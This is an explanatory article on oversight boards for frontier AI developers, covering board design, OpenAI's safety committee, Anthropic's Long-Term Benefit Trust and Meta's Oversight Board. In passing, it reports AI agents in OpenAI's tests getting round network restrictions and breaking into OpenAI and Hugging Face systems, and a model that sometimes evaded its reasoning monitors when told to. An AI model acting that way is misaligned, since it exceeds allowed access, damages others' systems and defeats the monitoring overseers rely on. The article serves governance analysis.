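# Oversight boards for AI systems: design, coordination and whether they can work

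## What an oversight board for AI is

An oversight board for artificial intelligence (AI) is a standing group, separate from an AI developer's day-to-day management, that reviews the developer's conduct and can advise, correct or stop it. Most discussion of such boards concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some existing boards consist of a few of the company's own directors, while others are separate legal entities. Many can only give advice, but a few can overrule the company on particular questions.

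Companies have experimented with oversight boards for AI for years, usually calling them ethics boards. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". That definition is loose enough to cover a group of employees who meet to discuss company values. Under a stricter definition, an oversight board needs some independence from management and some way to affect what the company does, even if only by publishing an opinion.

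The subject became more urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their most capable models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) responded in *Who Can Say No?* by asking who, inside or outside a company, has the authority to stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead.

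### Five things an oversight board is not

Every AI company has a board of directors, which sets strategy, is responsible for risk and can replace senior executives. An oversight board has a narrower job and usually no say over who runs the company. A committee of directors can also serve as an oversight board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee counts as one because its task is to review management's decisions on safety. Few companies have a similar committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies on whether a risk committee of directors oversees the company. OpenAI and the Korean firm Naver scored 90%, Anthropic 25%, and the other nine 10% or less. A low score may mean only that a company has not written its practice down, but in most cases the policies left the chief executive wide discretion over whether to proceed.

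Auditors and model evaluators report findings, but somebody else has to act on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that evaluators can look and warn but not stop. An evaluator tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can help with a cyberattack. An auditor's work is broader, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.

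The oversight boards that companies have set up so far have only the powers those companies granted them, whereas a regulator draws its power from law and can bind companies that never agreed to it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills, one still a discussion draft, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Supporters of boards accept their dependence on companies partly for the sake of speed. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), who are members of the board that Meta created to review its decisions on users' posts, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that legislation is necessary but too slow to keep up with each generation of technology. An essay in Just Security bases its case for boards on distrust of both states and companies, and recommends them as one layer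 of oversight alongside civil-society watchdogs and academic laboratories.

An internal safety team runs the tests, builds the safeguards and writes up the risks, and a board would review that work. The team's members know the models best, but they report, directly or indirectly, to the executives whose plans they may want to delay. Schuett and colleagues say an ethics board could also be a team of employees, but they acknowledge that management can disband such a board and that its members have less protection if they argue for unwelcome measures.

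"Oversight" can also mean something quite different: a person's supervision of a single AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses "human in the loop" for an arrangement in which people review and approve a system's actions before it carries them out. A person in this role might refuse to let a program make a payment, but has no say in whether the company should have released the program. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the same distinction between technical control, meaning that someone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system, and institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. A board is a form of institutional control, and it cannot stop a system if the technical means of doing so do not work.

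### The problem boards are meant to solve

The case for boards starts from the fact that a frontier developer's managers know more about their models than anyone outside the company and gain from releasing early, while other people bear much of the harm if a release goes wrong.

Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. They also found that when a developer gives an assessor more access, it can substantially influence what the assessor examines, when, and what gets published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

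Managers' knowledge is also limited. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board that relied only on managers for information would therefore have learned of the problem late.

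On early release, Schuett and colleagues recall that Google announced it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The potential harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that frontier AI firms capture the private gains but do not factor the costs of catastrophic risk into their decisions on release and scaling. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gave an extreme example, writing that developers stand to gain trillions from AI that could automate the economy, yet no one could hold them liable if the same AI caused human extinction. This is one respondent's view, not a finding of the study, but the same logic applies to smaller harms.

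Suppose delaying a model's release by a month would cost its developer $100 million in sales and reduce the expected damage from misuse by $300 million, of which the developer would have to pay a fifth. Waiting would save the developer $60 million but cost it $100 million, so it releases now, even though waiting would leave society as a whole $200 million better off. A board whose members gain nothing from the sales, and whose mandate counts damage to outsiders, would wait. But it would first have to estimate the reduction in damage, and the company holds most of the evidence. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model during the month, much of the benefit of waiting disappears, and no single company's board can prevent that.

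### Public benefit corporations and safety frameworks

Company law and company policy each offer a partial remedy, and boards often work alongside both.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), directors of a conventional corporation in Delaware, whose company law matters most here, may consider other people's interests only so far as this advances the shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and at least one specific public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

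The duty to balance profit with public benefit is weaker than it sounds. Under the Delaware Code, a director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by a model who owned no shares could not. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The dollar figure is lower for any listed company worth more than $100 million, so a fairly modest investor could sue a very large company. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the public has a right to see the report only if the company's own rules grant one. This legal form protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit but does little to compel the others to do so.

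A safety framework is a developer's published rules for how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. The rules typically take an if-then form. For example, if tests cannot rule out that a model would help a novice develop a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards before releasing it. Frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define the thresholds and what follows when a model crosses one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With a framework, an oversight board can ask whether the company has kept to its rules, which is a narrower question than the vague one of whether a model is safe enough, although the company still writes those rules and can change them.

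### Five design questions

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five areas: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They base their conclusions on the available options and a handful of past boards. Nobody had measured how much risk any of these boards prevented, so the conclusions are informed guesses.

A board's responsibilities come first, because they determine when it gets involved. A board might only advise the directors on matters such as research priorities, partnerships and fundraising. This reduces risk only if the directors are able and willing to act, since the board usually cannot force them. A board that reviews individual releases acts at a more decisive point, when the company can still hold back a dangerous model. A board could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, so that an engineer who finds a serious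 flaw, but whose boss wants to release the model anyway, can report it without going to the press. Schuett and colleagues find the whistleblower role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

A board's legal structure determines how much of its power the company can undo. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract with the company can oblige it to follow the board's decisions. This separation shields members from internal pressure, but the board may take longer to learn what is happening inside the company. An internal board, made up of employees, gets information easily and understands the company's habits, but it has little legal power and depends on good relations with the people it is meant to challenge.

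A company can steer its oversight board over time if it fills every vacancy, but has less control if the board chooses its own new members. The initial appointments can also make a board fail. Google shut down its external advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, following an outcry over two of the members. Part-time members are easier to recruit, but they will struggle to review complicated risk assessments in any depth. The ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser weapons, had two official meetings a year.

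Voting rules affect whether a board can act. If a decision requires too large a majority, or too many members present, the board will tend not to act, and if only the company can call a special meeting, the board may be useless in an emergency. A more important choice is whether the board makes binding decisions, which the company is obliged to carry out, or advisory recommendations, which it may reject. Schuett and colleagues expect binding decisions to reduce risk more, though even then a company that breaks its contract with the board faces, at worst, liability for the breach. If the company rejects an advisory board's recommendations, the members can only publicize their objections or resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned in public protest after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Their resignations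 effectively ended the board.

A board's resources include money, information and outside expertise. A company that pays its board directly gains influence over it, and paying into a trust several years ahead reduces that influence. The board can rely on information from managers, which is convenient but may be selective or late, or it can develop its own sources among employees, which takes time. Schuett and colleagues suspect that managers' reports will often be too optimistic and whistleblowers' reports too pessimistic, and advise boards to cross-check them. A board with a budget can also hire an audit firm, though it gains little by paying for an audit the company has already commissioned.

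These choices involve a trade-off. An external board with binding decisions would have the most power, but Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one because it takes power away from them. They also concede that other parts of a company already serve every function a board would, and they defend boards as an extra "layer of defense". An extra layer can backfire if safety staff count on the board to catch mistakes and check less carefully themselves, though they think clear expectations can limit this. Where a mistake could hurt very large numbers of people, a second check seems worthwhile, provided that the board does more than read the company's summary of its own tests, which would add very little.

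### Where a board can sit

A board's position relative to the companies it oversees settles several of these questions in advance. A board can be inside one company, outside but tied to one company, or shared by several companies. No frontier developer has a shared board yet, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its provisional name and intended tasks.

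| Position | Example | What it can do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one company | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Review safety decisions and demand reports; the full board of directors can reverse a decision | Its members are directors of the company they review |
| Outside, tied to one company | Meta's Oversight Board | Issue binding decisions on particular posts and advisory recommendations on policy | It covers content moderation, not the release of AI models |
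| Shared by several companies | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Set standards for testing before release, for incident reports and for certifying outside auditors | The plan, as reported in September 2026, did not set out enforcement powers |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also belongs in the middle row, although it chooses directors rather than ruling on cases. Yoshino and Lemos write that its appointees now hold a majority on the company's board.

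Unlike the other kinds, a shared board can hold every competitor to the same rule, so no company loses ground to the others by obeying it. It could also build more expertise than a board that sees only one company's models. But it is hard to set up, because competitors have to agree on its powers and each can hold out for weaker ones.

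## Authority: advising, stopping a release and choosing directors

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer wants to release a model on Monday, but the company's oversight board thinks it needs another month of testing. If the board can only advise, it can recommend a delay, but the chief executive can ignore it. If it can overrule the decision, it can hold the release until the testing is done. If its only power is to choose the company's directors, it has to find people who share its view, appoint them, and wait for them to instruct or replace the chief executive. By then customers may have been using the model for weeks.

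Choosing directors is a clumsy way to stop one release, but it affects far more of what a company does than the other two powers. Directors control the budget, the strategy and the chief executive's job, so whoever picks them can affect many decisions that never come up for a safety review. The power may work even if nobody uses it, because a chief executive who could lose the job over a reckless release is less likely to propose one. Overruling a decision is narrower and much less risky for the company, since a month's delay costs a month's sales, whereas a change of leadership can endanger the whole company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the company on model releases, and Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta on posts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors.

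### How OpenAI decides on a release

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's models. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the Foundation held a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion. The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board, so its members are formally outside the corporation, but most of them also sit on the corporation's board.

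A model goes through roughly four steps before release:

1. Staff test it for dangerous capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, which is OpenAI's safety framework. The highest threshold is called Critical. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), one way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards.
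3. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The company's leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the tests, and the committee can ask for more information, require changes or halt the release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can give advice, but it cannot stop a release or choose directors. Altman can reject its advice (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). OpenAI also writes the policy that gives the group its role. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules, and it faces penalties in California if it breaks that framework. According to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), the framework leaves out the group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the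 safeguards are sufficient. If so, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaking the rules that carry penalties.

The first two steps were changing during 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team behind the framework in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

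OpenAI's safety committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body that made recommendations to the full board. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* names Altman as one of its leaders, so the chief executive was helping to lead the group that reviewed his own decisions. Four months later OpenAI reconstituted the committee without him. Peters's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* lists the members as Zico Kolter (a computer scientist and the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee could now delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns, although it shared oversight of launches with the full board.

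### The committee's powers since October 2025

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made a series of promises to secure assurance that the attorneys general of California and Delaware would not object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records these promises. Under them, the committee may require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power matters because a committee that could only check whether the company had followed its framework would have to pass a model that complied with a bad rule.

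OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. A right to approve is stronger than a right to halt, because the company has to wait for the committee's decision. If the committee can only halt a release, the release goes ahead when the committee is slow or badly informed. The scope of the approval right is unclear. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorney general was to receive the contract, but as of September 2026 OpenAI had not published it or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

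OpenAI has also promised that, on safety and security, its directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must disregard the financial interests of stockholders. This protects a director who votes for a costly delay. It is less useful against a director who wants to release early, since anyone can sincerely argue that humanity benefits from having better models sooner.

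If the corporation ignored the committee, the Foundation could presumably sue under the contract, and California could take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco. The Foundation's full board could also remove the corporation's directors, but the committee could not do so alone. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they would be removing one another or themselves. The Foundation can even change the committee's authority, and the memorandum requires it only to notify the California Attorney General in advance, not to obtain consent.

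In October 2025 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. As chair he may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly get. OpenAI promised both states that within a year a second director would sit only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a minimum of two such directors, including the committee's chair. In July 2026 the company instead added two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

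In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second Foundation-only director. He also joined the committee and can observe the corporation's board but not vote there. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He seems very unlikely to let a model be released without close scrutiny, but his appointment does not change the committee's legal position, and the board that chose him could choose someone quite different next time.

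### Delays on the record

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, reports that Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more data before its final review, and waiting for an answer had delayed the model. Kolter also said that the company had not pushed back.

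This is evidence that a board has affected releases, and no comparable record exists for any other frontier developer's board. The evidence is thin, however, because Kolter did not publicly identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the delays were too short for anyone to mind. A refusal that cost the company a quarter's revenue would be a much better test. Nothing on the public record shows the committee permanently blocking a model.

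The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, would have been an obvious occasion for the committee to act. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, the company confirmed that Astra was Critical, said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later.

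Competent people could disagree about whether waiting two more weeks, or two more months, would have been wiser. Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security restrictions, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. The model had more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. An oversight board exists to make this kind of judgment. Neither of OpenAI's two September accounts mentions the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether it demanded the delay, approved the release after a hard argument or was only briefed.

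Later that month OpenAI postponed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and the company worried about unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns and that its head of safety systems explained the decision. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Companies sometimes hold models back on their own initiative, so a delay is evidence that a board works only if someone shows that the board caused it.

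The committee's clearest power, to halt releases, also comes into play rather late. No release was pending when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Not For Private Gain identifies several points when someone could have stopped the tests. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was not necessary. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later, after patching it, the company resumed its cyber evaluations. A power to halt releases would not have applied to any of these decisions. The committee's approval right might have, since its remit covers both the development and deployment of OpenAI's models, but nobody outside OpenAI has established whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

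The committee also needs the practical capacity to use its authority. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial, reported that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The coalition reads the evidence with some suspicion, and OpenAI may be providing help it has not disclosed. Even so, a handful of part-time directors could not trace an incident like July's through the company's systems without substantial help from the people they were supposed to check.

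### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a different power, that of choosing directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created the Trust to supply accountability that the public benefit corporation form lacks. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

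Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust initially chose one of the company's five directors and was due to choose three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust also had a right to advance notice of certain important board actions. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Trust could appoint and remove four of the board's seven directors.

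Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the offering, divides control among several classes of stock:

| Class of stock | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the majority of directors; no general vote |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
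| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on any general matter, so they control the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. They cannot use those votes to elect or dismiss the Trust's four directors. Before the offering, common stockholders elected two of the other three directors and investors with voting preferred shares elected the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The offering thus strengthened the founders mainly at the expense of other investors.

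A body with the right to appoint most of a company's directors can lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026 the Trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. If they had disagreed with the other three directors, the vote would have been tied, and under the company's certificate at the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie. The Trust could have prevented this by appointing a fourth director, though it may have had innocent reasons for the delay.

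The trustees have no vote on releases. To stop a dangerous model, they could replace directors, who could then order the chief executive to wait. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the company refer a risky release to its board, so the trustees might hear about a release only after it had happened. No public record shows the Trust blocking a release, or dismissing a director because of one. The Trust might still have changed Anthropic's behaviour, because executives may avoid proposals that they expect its directors to oppose. Outsiders have no good way to measure that effect, and it would be generous to assume that it is large.

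The Trust's choice of directors is also a little puzzling, since its purpose is the safe development of AI. Of the three in place in October, one had run Netflix, another the finances of Microsoft and General Motors, and the third the drug company Novartis. They know how to supervise a large company, which is valuable, but none became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. A board of safety researchers might supervise the rest of the business badly, but the Trust had four seats to fill and could have given one to a safety researcher.

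### Who can change the Trust

The Trust's power comes from two documents. The company's certificate of incorporation creates the special stock and the board seats, and a separate trust agreement governs the trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Changing the certificate is difficult. Under Delaware's general company law, the board has to approve an amendment before the stockholders vote on it. Directors chosen by the Trust could block an amendment at the first stage, and the founders could block it at the second. Under the certificate in force before the offering, converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stockholder. loops inferred that any means of dismantling the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement.

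Under the original design, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, according to the account from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust. Neither group could do it alone, which fits Stokel-Walker's description of a structure that several parties would have to agree to change. The two groups' combined power would help explain why Anthropic created a class of stock that lets employees vote only on a few limited matters.

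Yoshino and Lemos complained in July 2026 that the trust agreement was not public and that stockholders had "little-understood powers to override trust decisions". loops also described the agreement as unpublished in early October. Both accounts predate the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, so they are poor evidence of what the public can see now. The filing disclosed the Trust's control of the board, its lack of other votes and the founders' 50.1%. The description of the Trust as operating in "near-total opacity" is therefore out of date about its main powers, but more accurate about its conduct. Investors can learn from a prospectus who may remove a director, but not what the trustees discuss, what they ask the company for, or how they judge whether a director is doing well.

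### The removal and return of Sam Altman

All these arrangements assume that a company will obey a body with the legal right to command it. OpenAI's board tested that assumption in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole organisation, including the subsidiary that investors had funded, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. On November 17 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later he was set to return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

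Nobody seriously disputed the directors' right to dismiss Altman. The directors lost because other people could, without needing a vote, do more damage to OpenAI than the directors could bear.

The most important of these people were the staff. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. One signatory, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was among the four directors who had voted to dismiss him. Loyalty and money probably both played a part. Employees expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless. An AI developer's value lies largely in what its researchers know, so if they had left, the board would have kept legal control of a company that had lost most of its value.

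Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave practical by offering jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held rights to much of its technology. The offer meant that hundreds of people could move together and carry on with much the same work. If they had needed to find new employers separately, many might have changed their minds. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return, and they had influence because OpenAI would soon need more of their money.

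The directors weakened their position by accusing Altman of a lack of candour without giving examples. Staff had to decide within a weekend whom to believe, weighing a vague charge from directors they hardly knew against a clear demand from an executive they worked with every day. One of the directors, Helen Toner, gave a fuller account on a podcast in 2024 and again at the 2026 trial. Lopatto, who reported on her testimony, writes that Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

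A better explanation seems unlikely to have saved the directors on its own. It might have divided the staff, which would have made Microsoft's offer worth less. But employees would still have had a financial interest in Altman's return, and the directors may have had legal reasons to keep quiet. Later accounts perhaps dwell on the explanation because it was the one part of the crisis fully within the directors' control.

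The case also has limits as a lesson about safety. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, although the people involved still disagree about what happened. No frontier developer's board is known to have dismissed a chief executive over a specific dangerous model. Staff might support a board that did so if the danger were obvious to them, or they might resist harder if they had spent a year building the model and thought the board was wrong.

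### What the later structures repair

OpenAI's present arrangement deals with some of these weaknesses. The committee's chair, Kolter, now has a right to the information that the corporation's directors receive, so he should not have to learn about a launch from Twitter. The committee can also delay a model, which is a less drastic step than the directors' most visible move in 2023, when they dismissed an executive they distrusted and threatened everybody's job. The committee has apparently delayed a model twice without a fight, probably because a delay puts almost nobody's job at risk. A board that has already said no on small matters may find it easier to say no on a large one, because staff have got used to the idea that it can.

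The attorneys general could also be useful allies. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the corporation must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to a weakening of its power to appoint directors. A board under pressure to give up its powers over a weekend could point out that it was not free to do so, which the directors could not do in 2023.

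Staff can still leave, however, and investors can still refuse to pay for the next data centre. The Foundation could also lose money, since it holds a stake in OpenAI that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If a long halt to a major model took 10% off OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it had planned to spend on curing diseases and other causes. Its directors are supposed to ignore stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, but their own charity is one of those stockholders. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

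OpenAI has done least to have the committee explain its decisions. The corporation has promised to publish a report on its mission every year, but the memorandum does not oblige the committee to give public reasons when it delays or approves a model. If the committee ever ordered a halt that the company's leaders opposed, it would have to win over the staff within days, and most of them would have had little chance to see how it reasons. Publishing short explanations of its ordinary decisions, with security details removed, would take little work and would give it a reputation to rely on in such a dispute. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and by that standard nobody can yet say much about the committee.

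Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold stock without votes, but that may not prevent a repeat of Microsoft's role in 2023. Microsoft did not need votes because it had money, computing power and jobs to offer. Public stockholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes a company that expects to ask investors for years of patience while it spends billions. Investors might lose that patience if the Trust stopped a profitable model.

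Suppose the Trust's four directors dismissed Amodei over a dangerous release. The founders could keep him on the board, since they control the other three seats. OpenAI's staff helped defeat its board in 2023 by threatening to resign in support of Altman. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's staff would not need to make that threat if they sided with Amodei, because they and the founders could together lawfully overrule the Trust.

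That may be a reasonable safeguard against a terrible mistake by the five trustees, since no voter chose them and no one else could easily correct them. It also makes the Trust weakest when the founders and staff agree and are wrong, which is when an outside check would matter most. But Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

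## Independence: money, membership and Meta's Oversight Board

A company can give a board every power described so far and still have little to fear from it, if the members expect an unwelcome decision to cost them their budget or their seats. A board is independent to the extent that it can decide against the company without losing its money, members, information or existence. That depends on the answers to five questions:

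- Who pays for the board, and can they stop paying?
- Who appoints its members, and who can remove them?
- Who decides what the board examines?
- Who supplies its information?
- Who can change its rules or close it?

A board can be independent in one respect but not in another. A company could fund a board ten years in advance but never send it a difficult case. Or it could let the board choose its own members and cases but give it only enough money for six months. Anthropic's trustees, for example, elect their own successors but serve for only a year at a time.

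Meta's Oversight Board is the best real-world test of these arrangements. It has worked in public since 2020 and publishes its governing documents, so outsiders can compare what Meta promised with what happened.

### Origin and structure

Facebook, as Meta was then called, created the board after facing privacy scandals and allegations in 2018 that it had contributed to human rights abuses and electoral interference. This account comes from *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, which Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote as the board's co-chairs, so it is an insider's view. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said at the time that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own.

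The Oversight Board mainly decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users who disagree with Meta's decision on a post can appeal to the board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board picks a small number of cases, rules on each and publishes its reasons. It can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta can ask it for an opinion on a policy question. By July 2026 the board had 20 members from around the world.

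Meta pays the board through a trust, which it set up in Delaware in October 2019. Delaware law lets people create a trust to serve a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. It also lets the creator divide the work among several trustees (Business Law Today, 2019). A corporate trustee holds and invests the Oversight Board Trust's money. Three to six individual trustees decide how to spend it and manage a company, owned by the trust, that runs the board from day to day.

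### Money that Meta cannot take back

The current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026) makes the trust irrevocable, so Meta cannot demand back money it has paid in if it dislikes a ruling. But the agreement does not oblige Meta to fund the board's future work, so this protection lasts only until the money already paid in runs out.

Meta committed $130 million when it launched the board, another $150 million in 2022 and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the year's funding significantly, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs.

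In May Meta gave the board another $13 million to keep it running through 2028 (heise online, *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*). That would have covered about five months at the 2024 rate. The payment did not necessarily change Meta's plans for after 2028 (techyes, *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028*, 2026).

There is no public evidence that Meta cut the budget to punish the board. Platformer linked the cuts to Meta's move towards automated moderation and its need to save money for AI infrastructure. But Meta does not have to give a reason, so members who had criticised the company could not be sure the cuts weren't punishment. Future members may be a little more careful about criticising Meta without being asked.

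A company that wanted to remove this doubt could give its board an endowment. At a 4% annual return, a board costing $30 million a year would need $750 million, which is less than half a percent of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. More cheaply, the company could fund the board five years ahead and add another year's money each year. If the company stopped paying, the board would have years to say so in public and look for money elsewhere.

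### Members and trustees

Meta's promises of independence are strongest for the board's members. They serve at most three terms of three years each, according to the charter published by the Oversight Board (2023), and the terms are staggered. Meta cannot dismiss members, and its current and former employees and the spouses of current employees cannot join. Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019) records the rule that the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

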